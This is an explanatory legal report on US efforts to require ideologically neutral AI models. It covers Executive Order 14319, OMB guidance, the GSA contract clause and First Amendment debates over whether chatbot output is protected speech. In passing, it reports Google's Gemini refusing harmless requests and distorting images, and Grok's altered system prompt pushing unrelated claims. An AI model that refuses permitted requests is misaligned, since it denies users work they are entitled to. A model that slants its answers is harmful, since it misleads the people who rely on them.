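# Legal limits on government mandates for ideologically neutral AI models

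## What a neutrality mandate is and which legal concepts apply

A neutrality mandate is any government requirement or pressure that an AI model's answers be politically or ideologically neutral. The most direct example is Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which US President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which it calls the Unbiased AI Principles. LLMs are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language. Whether a government may lawfully demand neutrality depends on the means it uses. A requirement that is lawful in a purchase contract may be unlawful in a statute that binds every developer.

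The order grew out of complaints that AI models lean left, or that their makers had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Some measurements support the claim that models lean left. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), reported a Washington Post analysis in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. To support the claim about diversity, Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

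Trump named no companies, but the first incident fits Google's Gemini. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024, after some of its pictures went viral. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described them as historically inaccurate and often lacking white people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Trump says the developer put diversity ahead of accuracy. Both accounts trace the pictures to deliberate tuning, but they differ on whether Google intended the result. That difference matters legally because the order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments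 "intentionally". It is also a little odd that two of the three incidents concern images, since the order's binding terms cover models that produce language and leave other kinds of AI to later guidance.

Opponents made the reverse complaint as soon as Trump signed the order. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, a news report published by WCCB Charlotte, compared the order to China's practice of moulding AI systems to the ruling party's values.

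### Where a model's slant comes from

A developer builds a model in stages, and a political lean can enter at any of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model on example answers and on human raters' rankings of competing answers, which shapes how it responds, including on political questions. The developer can then add a system prompt (standing written instructions that the model receives before the user's prompt), a classifier that blocks certain requests, or a filter that alters an answer before the user sees it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes this sequence and notes that developers disclose only part of it, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

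Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training contributes to a model's political lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three families of open models. Most documents had no political content, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of between about 1.7 and 6.3. The researchers then compared the positions in the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues and found a strong correlation, 0.88 on average. The correlation was already present in most of the base models, which had not yet gone through post-training. They acknowledge that a correlation does not prove that the text caused the lean. Moreover, the most lopsided dataset was one used in post-training.

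Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, attribute more of the slant to post-training. They described conflicts between two countries to seven small open models, testing each before and after post-training, and made the models choose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. The two studies can both be right, because loyalty to a country differs from a left-right lean, and a forced choice may not reveal a preference that a base model holds. Together they leave open how much of any model's slant its developer chose.

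The cause of a model's output can be much easier to identify when it lies in the system prompt. For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, as heise online reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and has since published Grok's prompts.

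The law may treat a rule differently depending on which stage of building or running a model it regulates. A rule on training text would govern which documents a company may collect and use. A rule on post-training would govern the guidelines a company writes for contested questions. Timoneda observes that writing these guidelines means deciding which questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. Such decisions look much like an editor's, and a developer's claim to constitutional protection is probably strongest here. An order to publish the system prompt would not regulate the model's answers, but it would force the company to speak about itself. A rule on the answers themselves would cover the effects of every stage, including an ideological lean that the model absorbed from its training text and that nobody at the company intended.

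### The means a government can use

A legislature could enact a mandate such as "An AI model must give politically neutral answers" as a law binding all developers, whoever their customers are. The Trump America AI Act, a federal bill, goes partway toward such a law. According to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026), it would require every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a yearly independent audit for viewpoint discrimination or discrimination by political affiliation.

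The government can also act as a customer and make neutrality a condition of purchase, in which case a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. Executive Order 14319 takes this approach. In it, Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause in autumn 2026 that reserves the government's right to test LLMs for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon followed on 20 October with template language that its contracting staff can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

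Officials can also threaten a company without writing a rule. *Jawboning* is informal government pressure on a private party to change what it says or carries, and *retaliation* is government punishment for what a party has already said. The closest example involves Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Trump called the company "woke" and radical-left and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, as 商傳媒 reported. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw it as a national security threat. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, so it is an example of government pressure on an AI developer but not of enforced neutrality.

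A deception theory is based on consumer protection law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating some political slant in AI systems as a deceptive business practice. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as companies that distort a system's outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC calls this *steering*. Under this theory, the offence is concealing the objective. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a company may be able to avoid it by being truthful about its model's aims.

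The lightest requirement is a disclosure duty, which lets developers build any model they like but makes them report on it. In March 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill that would create such a duty, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094). According to the online tracker *AI state legislation*, the bill would make LLM developers disclose their training methods, purposes, risks and evaluation protocols, and would impose no other obligation. A disclosure duty becomes part of a neutrality mandate when developers must disclose something political, such as an instruction about how to answer questions on abortion.

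### The American concepts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech only against the government. Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's statement that it "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors". A user who thinks a chatbot is biased therefore has no First Amendment claim against the company that made it, but the company may have one against a government that tries to correct the bias.

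A rule is *content-based* if it singles out a subject, such as abortion or elections. It is *viewpoint discrimination* if the treatment depends on the opinion expressed, so that only one side of an issue may speak. The law review article *Content Under Pressure* (2022) explains that courts presume both invalid when the government restricts or compels private speech. Courts regard viewpoint discrimination as the worse of the two. In a March 2026 Supreme Court decision on therapists' speech, Justice Neil Gorsuch called it an "egregious form" of content regulation, according to Constitutional Law Reporter.

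How closely a court examines a speech rule depends on the kind of burden the rule imposes. Under *strict scrutiny*, the usual test for content-based rules, a rule stands only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech and Press* (2014) describes narrow tailoring as using the least restrictive means. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to pass. Cleveland State University's *First Amendment* gives a version for rules on the time, place and manner of speech, which must apply regardless of content, be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, and leave speakers other good ways to communicate their message. A few categories of speech fall outside the strict test, and the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Chiles v. Salazar* lists fraud among them. Much of the appeal of a deception theory is that a regulator who can show that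 a company misled its customers has an easier case than one who objects to the company's opinions.

*Compelled speech* is government action that forces someone to express, carry or alter a message. Constitutional protection for speech also covers the choice to stay silent, so even a modest labelling duty can be challenged. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argues that mandatory disclaimers on lawful AI output make developers express views they may not hold (FIRE, 2026).

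*Government speech* is the government's own expression, and the government may choose its viewpoint. A health department can campaign against smoking without giving tobacco companies equal time. A chatbot that an agency runs under its own name is arguably government speech, but the chatbot that the agency's developer offers to the public is not.

An *unconstitutional condition* is a condition on a government benefit or contract that burdens a right the government could not restrict directly. On the day Trump signed the order, CDT noted in a comment reported by Axios that the Supreme Court does not let the government use its spending power to control what contractors say outside the contract. It is legally much safer for an agency to specify how its own copy of a model answers than to require the vendor to retune the version everyone else uses.

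### When "be neutral" takes a side

An official who applies a neutrality mandate has to judge opinions, even though the mandate's wording favours nobody. Suppose the official asks two models whether systemic racism exists in the United States. One says it does and cites research, and the other says the matter is disputed. To grade them, the official must first decide whether the question has a factual answer and, if it has none, where the middle lies. Either way, the official passes one answer and fails the other because of the opinion in it, which is the definition of viewpoint discrimination.

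Trump's order makes some of these decisions in advance. Its opening section lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts that distort AI when incorporated into it, and its only example of an ideological dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Axios reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one". In an article carried by Jewish World Review, Samir Jain of CDT concluded that the order is itself not neutral because it rules out some left-leaning views and no right-leaning ones. Defenders can reply that the list is in the statement of purpose, and that the binding sentence bars partisan judgments of every kind unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

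Looser wording does not remove the problem. The GSA cut most of the references to the Unbiased AI Principles from its 2026 clause, but Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. She worried that the phrase could let officials declare some content ideological and refuse to deal with the company that produces it. R Street Institute's *Trump’s woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* similarly argues that, without definitions, this administration and later ones can interpret the demand for models free of "top-down" bias as they please.

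A drafter can reduce the official's discretion by requiring a model to treat both parties alike. For example, a model that will write a poem praising a Democratic senator must also write one praising a Republican. The official can then compare the two answers without having to judge whether either is correct, which is much closer to viewpoint neutrality. But someone still has to choose which pairs to compare, and a rule that applies only to political answers is still content-based, so as a general law it would ordinarily face strict scrutiny.

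Much of the disagreement over Executive Order 14319 is about whether to focus on what it requires or on how it imposes the requirement. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* treats the demand as top-down censorship and a violation of the First Amendment. R Street Institute thinks a conflict with the First Amendment is unlikely because the order does not directly regulate how companies make or use LLMs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also finds the order probably constitutional, in a conclusion reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. Hughes (2025), in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, attributes the tension to the fact that the government may not outlaw types of speech but may use its spending to send a message. The procurement defence is good only while the demand is limited to the contract. It would not help a legislature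 that imposed the same two principles on every developer by law, and it would do little for an agency that used a contract to change what a company's public chatbot tells everyone else.

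## What the US federal purchasing rules demand

Executive Order 14319 binds federal agencies, and its terms bind an AI company only if the company signs a contract that includes them. A vendor's lawyer therefore has to read the order, the White House budget office's instructions for carrying it out, and the clauses in agency contracts. Trump's order told agencies to refuse models that favour "ideological dogmas", but the clause that the GSA has required since October 2026 mainly obliges vendors to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy. The clause also lets the government test a model for ideological content and suspend it at any time.

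### Executive Order 14319

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register, allows agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two Unbiased AI Principles. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model asked for facts or analysis must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. No LLM meets this requirement if it is read literally, because every LLM sometimes gets facts wrong. Trump seems to have anticipated this, since he told the budget office to "account for technical limitations" in its guidance and to leave vendors room to comply in different ways.

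The ideological neutrality principle requires the model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars the developer from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments into the model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible" to the user.

This exception is wide. A user who asks for a speech in favour of gun control can have one. A developer may also be able to keep its model's slant if it publishes that slant. Trump instructed the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. On that reading, the principle largely requires disclosure. A cautious lawyer would not rely completely on this reading, because the exception appears only in the sentence about developers,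 not the one about the model. But section 4 describes the whole principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", which favours the lenient reading.

The order has a section of definitions, but it covers only "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". It leaves "ideological", "partisan" and "neutral" undefined. The nearest thing to a definition of DEI is in the statement of purpose, where Trump lists what it includes in the context of AI:

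- suppressing or distorting factual information about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races or sexes
- incorporating concepts such as systemic racism
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

A vendor can test a model for false statements or discrimination, but it is much harder to know what "incorporation" of a concept means. The word could cover a model that treats systemic racism as established fact, or one that merely explains the idea to a student who asks.

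Each agency's new LLM contracts must require the vendor to pay *decommissioning costs*, the expense of taking the system out of service, if the agency terminates the contract for noncompliance. The agency must first give the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. Trump set no cap on these costs and did not say how to calculate them. Agencies must also revise existing contracts where practicable. Trump left the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate".

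### The budget office's instructions

On 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought, the OMB director, restated both principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI", so the instructions that purchasing staff follow omit the only dogma that Trump named in the binding part of the order.

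The memorandum applies to any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency intends to use or modify it, and to LLMs inside other software. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies may skip the requirements for models under a free open-source licence, but should still check these models against the principles before using them. Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the memorandum for them where practicable. An agency that buys an image or voice generator must, where practicable, use the guidance to decide what documents to request. The guidance therefore at least loosely covers the kind of image tool that Trump complained about.

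For every LLM purchase, the agency must request a minimum set of materials:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the Unbiased AI Principles, for which a general inbox is enough

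Large developers probably already have most of this on their websites. None of it requires a company to take a position on what neutrality is.

An agency can ask for much more if it thinks the planned use calls for it. Vought says that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, but that an LLM that answers the public may call for extra documents. The agency can then request system prompts, particularly those that tell the model how to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". It can also ask which outputs the vendor's filters restrict, and request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as tests with pairs of prompts on political topics. A reseller may have to disclose any filters, prompts or further training it has added to another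 company's model.

Under this longer list, an agency may also ask about any change a vendor made to comply with a regulation from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". The wording is broad enough to cover US state laws as well as foreign rules, the obvious targets. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state rule on algorithmic discrimination might have to tell a federal buyer about it.

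Vought set no minimum score and prescribed no test. Agencies must judge from the documents whether a model complies, and he accepted that the documents will vary. Vendors closer to the original developer can usually supply more, while a reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. He also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

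Vought's memorandum told agencies to identify certain requirements, evidently those covering the two lists of documents, as *material* to a vendor's eligibility and payment. The stated purpose is to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct an identified case of noncompliance. The memorandum does not mention that materiality is also an element of liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal statute against defrauding the government. A vendor that knowingly misdescribes its bias testing to win a contract could therefore face liability under that act as well as termination.

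Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and add to them a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts, and should do so before using any option to extend them. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date, and terms a vendor has already signed would ordinarily outlast the memorandum.

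### The GSA clause and its drafts

The GSA intended its clause, 552.239-7001, for government-wide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule and OASIS+, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Most of the clause concerns government data, including who owns it and whether a vendor may train on it. The neutrality terms are a small part of the text and changed more than once.

The GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and another in March, then opened a formal comment period on a revised version on 17 June, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The agency issued the final text in late September and made it mandatory for new solicitations from 19 October. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general, while the later versions concern LLMs.

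| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogma named | Diversity, equity, inclusion | None | None |
| Ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Standard of effort | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Role of the Unbiased AI Principles | Contractor must work towards them | Contractor must meet them | Contractor must supply related documents on request |

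The March draft followed the executive order closely. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) quotes the draft's demand for a "neutral, non-partisan tool" that does not favour dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The draft also repeated the ban on intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, but required vendors only to make commercial efforts to ensure that their systems complied.

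The GSA's June draft stopped naming DEI but tightened the neutrality obligation. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* calls the neutrality terms the one area where the draft became stricter, because the GSA had deleted the reference to commercial efforts and contractors would have to ensure compliance. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* describes the duty as ensuring that an LLM was "developed and monitored" in accordance with the principles. That is a lot to promise for a company that resells a model it did not build. Jenner & Block pointed out that some AI providers in the supply chain may have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting a government contract.

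The final clause dropped most of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the new duty to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions with priority for accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. These terms repeat the executive order's truth-seeking principle nearly word for word, but add an effort standard. The only counterpart to the order's neutrality principle is the contractor's duty to provide documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles if the government asks. Because a second "must" comes before the words about uncertainty, an official could argue that reasonable efforts are not enough for that part of the duty.

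The final clause also seems to fall short of what Trump ordered. He told agencies to include terms requiring the LLM to comply with both principles, and the GSA's text no longer directly requires this. An agency that orders through a GSA contract still has to follow M-26-04, so it may well add neutrality terms to its own order, which a vendor that reads only the GSA clause could miss.

The GSA issued the text as a *class deviation*, which changes its purchasing regulation ahead of formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may use a deviation at once and must use it from its effective date. It lasts until the GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Officers may add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means the vendor should get something in return.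 Koses, the GSA's senior procurement executive, wrote the memorandum mainly to shorten the agency's regulations, but it permits new language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. Issuing the clause before the rulemaking is a possible ground for a legal challenge.

### Testing, suspension and cost

Both the March draft and the final clause provide for government testing. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reported that the GSA proposed in March to assess systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" with its own undisclosed benchmarks. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for vendors to train models to pass them, but a vendor that fails cannot check whether the test was fair. Baker Botts complained that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. It warned that the government might treat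 testing models for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, as prohibited ideology.

The final clause keeps the four subjects and adds "other factors determined by the Government". The assessments are automated and, according to Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, cover the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for the assessments. Testing this configuration is narrower than testing the vendor's public chatbot but more useful to the agency, because a system prompt or filter can change the answers considerably.

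The GSA removed the rule against encoding ideological judgments but kept the right to look for ideological content, so a vendor could do badly on a test for something the clause no longer expressly forbids. Will reports that the government may suspend use of an LLM "at any time", so suspension does not depend on a breach. The June draft had allowed suspension until the vendor satisfactorily addressed performance issues, so the vendor knew how to end it.

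Vendors did better on cost. The June draft capped liability, safeguarded disclosed information and protected trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring. The final clause limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause to 25 per cent of the affected order, so a vendor would owe at most $1 million on a $4 million order. The executive order has no such limit, but it still requires agencies to allow the vendor a reasonable period to cure before charging it.

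The clause also sets short deadlines for reporting. A contractor has seven calendar days to notify the government of a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. Zava notes that the period runs from the day the contractor identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after users have seen the new behaviour. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

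When a vendor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. The agency could use that time to ask both models the same political questions.

### What industry asked for

The GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer of 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, partly because of the Unbiased AI Principles. Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule.

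Several objections were about who should have to comply. The software trade association BSA asked the GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers and exempt service providers unless they build custom systems for the government, because service providers would probably be unable to comply. Nvidia wanted the obligations to apply wherever government data goes, regardless of who developed the model.

The GSA accepted Nvidia's principle in part, so subcontractors now come under the clause only if they handle government data. It did not accept BSA's. The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause even when another company built the model, and must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. The softer standard for the model's answers eases this burden, since a reseller no longer has to ensure that someone else's model is neutral. The phrase "reasonable efforts" replaces the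 March draft's "commercial efforts", though the two may mean much the same in practice.

BSA had asked for a wider exception for commercial products, and Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft already exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products. But the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data passes through the LLM. It excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally.

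The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several of the June changes, including a narrower licence for the government and stronger protection for vendors' intellectual property. It also asked for a phased timetable. The GSA made the clause mandatory about three weeks after issuing it. Vendors of *agentic* systems, which carry out tasks in several steps, must provide a record of the system's intermediate actions, but if a product cannot yet do this when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop the capability on a best-effort basis.

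Critics of the neutrality terms were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly.

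### Duties to document and duties to change the model

Most of a vendor's duties now involve providing information. The vendor must hand over policies, model cards and, on request, system prompts and evaluation results. It must also report harmful changes, give the government access for testing and keep records of what an agentic system did. A company can do all of this without changing any of its model's answers. These duties still carry risks for the company, because a system prompt may reveal commercially valuable methods and critics can quote a published evaluation.

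A smaller group of terms concerns the model itself. One is the executive order's neutrality principle, to the extent that a vendor cannot satisfy it by disclosure. Another is the GSA's phrase "design, train, and configure." A vendor can configure the government's copy with a separate system prompt and leave its public product alone. Similarly, under M-26-04, agencies may ask about tools that let them add their own instructions to the vendor's. But design and training usually happen before any sale, and a developer typically trains one model for all its customers, so changing the training for the government alone would mean paying to maintain a second model. Nothing in the order, the memorandum or the GSA clause expressly requires a vendor to change its public product, but a duty about training can have that effect, which matters to whether the terms are constitutional.

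Four advocacy groups raised this concern about the March draft, which they described as part of a broader effort to use procurement to influence the "development decisions of AI companies" (CDT, EFF, PD and EPIC, 2026). The final clause reduces the formal duty, but an agency that dislikes a model's answers can still suspend it without first proving a breach. The vendor may then decide that retraining the model costs less than losing the customer. Anex-Ries told Will that the clause still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor.

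## Whether a model's answers count as protected speech

A vendor that retrains its model to keep a government customer has a free-speech claim only if the government has burdened somebody's expression, and it is hard to say whose expression a chatbot's answer is. The developer might count as the speaker because its choices shaped the answer. The user might count as a speaker when using the model to write something, or as a listener who wants to read what it produces. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes a split among American scholars. Some would protect the output at least on the basis of users' rights to receive information and create their own speech, while others would give it no such protection.

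How courts classify a model's answers affects how much protection those answers receive. A law that restricts a speaker's own words because of their content ordinarily faces strict scrutiny. Salib (2024) explains in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that courts are more lenient when a law restricts something that merely helps people speak, such as a loudspeaker, or when only listeners have rights at stake.

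### The case for protection

Those who argue that a model's answers are protected speech often start with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas, as books, plays and films do, and that free-speech principles "do not vary" when a new medium appears. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that LLMs are legally no different from games or social media, relying on *Brown* and on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Court protected social media platforms' editorial choices.

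*Brown* establishes that software, such as a video game, can carry its makers' speech, but a court would still have to decide whether an LLM does. Nobody at an AI company has read the answer a user sees, whereas a game's designers write or approve most of its content.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health*, also from 2011, partly fills this gap. Vermont had restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records that showed what individual doctors prescribed. The Supreme Court struck the law down and reaffirmed that creating and disseminating information is speech. Nobody had compiled those records to make a point, so a developer can argue that an answer about tax law deserves protection even if nobody at the company meant to express anything by it. However, the Court did not decide whether to make an exception for data that a state regards as a mere commodity. It did not need to, because Vermont's law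 singled out particular speakers and, like a neutrality mandate, particular content.

Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are "inclined to say yes" on whether AI output is protected, partly because of the rights of a program's creators but probably more because of its users' rights to listen and to speak. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, expects AI output to stay subject to defamation law and the other established exceptions to First Amendment protection.

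Users could claim that a neutrality mandate restricts their own speech. For example, if someone asks a model to draft a speech against a new housing development, a law that forbids one-sided drafts interferes with the speech that person wants to give. This claim would be weak against Executive Order 14319, which allows partisan judgments that a user asks for. It would be much stronger against a statute that required neutral answers even when users asked for one-sided ones.

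The listener's claim does not depend on finding a human author. A participant in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech* notes that the Supreme Court has often recognised an interest in receiving ideas. Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, describes a possible doctrine centred on listeners in the abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026). She assumes that AI output is speech and that no human created it. She would drop the rules that require proof of a speaker's guilty state of mind, since those rules exist to keep human speakers from being scared into silence. A state could therefore hold companies responsible for output that endangers users. But she would keep First Amendment coverage as a guard against "self-interested or clumsy regulation" of output that people value.

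Advocates of protection also warn about the consequences of losing it. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what a model may produce. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) more cautiously claims protection for "many" chatbot outputs. These consequences are a good reason to want protection, but they do not identify whose speech the government would be restricting.

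### The case against

Salib argues that no person with First Amendment rights communicates anything through a model's answers. He begins with developers. To speak through software, a person has to choose a message and work to make the software convey it. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, did this. An LLM's developer instead wants a system that can discuss almost anything. Salib cites an answer from GPT-4 about the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about and have no opinions on.

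Salib argues that post-training does not turn a model's answers into its developer's speech. He compares it to teaching a child to be kind. If the child then says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody takes this as a statement by the mother, who may dislike Jennifer. Likewise, a model trained to hold Buddhist values would still answer questions about the Beatles, and most of what it said would have nothing to do with its developer's message.

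On Salib's account, a model's output is usually not the user's speech either, because users usually ask for something they have not already thought of. Someone who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine has not written the haiku, but they become a speaker when they adopt it, for instance by posting it under their own name. Salib makes an exception for a model that repeats the user's text word for word.

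The model cannot claim the right either. Salib notes that foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, however thoughtful their speech, and that a federal appeals court refused to extend those rights to a talking cat. The developer's status as a corporation does not help, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, and if none of them is speaking, the company has no speech right to assert.

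Others argue that the output is not speech at all. Navaroli (2026), in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, describes a proposed test called *speech certainty*, under which something counts as speech only if the speaker knows what they said when they said it. Its proponents say that the test would exclude the output of every system trained by gradient descent, from spam filters to chatbots. Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting a model's numerical values to reduce its errors. Navaroli also cites the older description of LLMs as parrots that stitch words together without regard to meaning. Salib opposes protection but rejects the parrot argument, because LLMs can generalise to problems outside their training data. He thinks their output may well be speech, but by a speaker without rights.

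The remaining objection is that a model is a product. On this view, a chatbot that harms its user is like a car with bad brakes, and the law can require a safer design without censoring anyone. The comparison works for some defects, such as a missing age check. It is much less convincing when the alleged defect is a left-leaning account of immigration, because the only way to fix that is to change the opinion the chatbot expresses.

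### What courts have decided

The best-known American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app where he talked to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds, but Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed on 21 May 2025.

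Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to a news report carried by MTSU. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. The companies had compared the app to video games. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) reported that the deciding question for Conway was how a chatbot resembles media that already have protection, and she found that the companies had not answered it. She wrote that they had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also drew on remarks about AI in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*.

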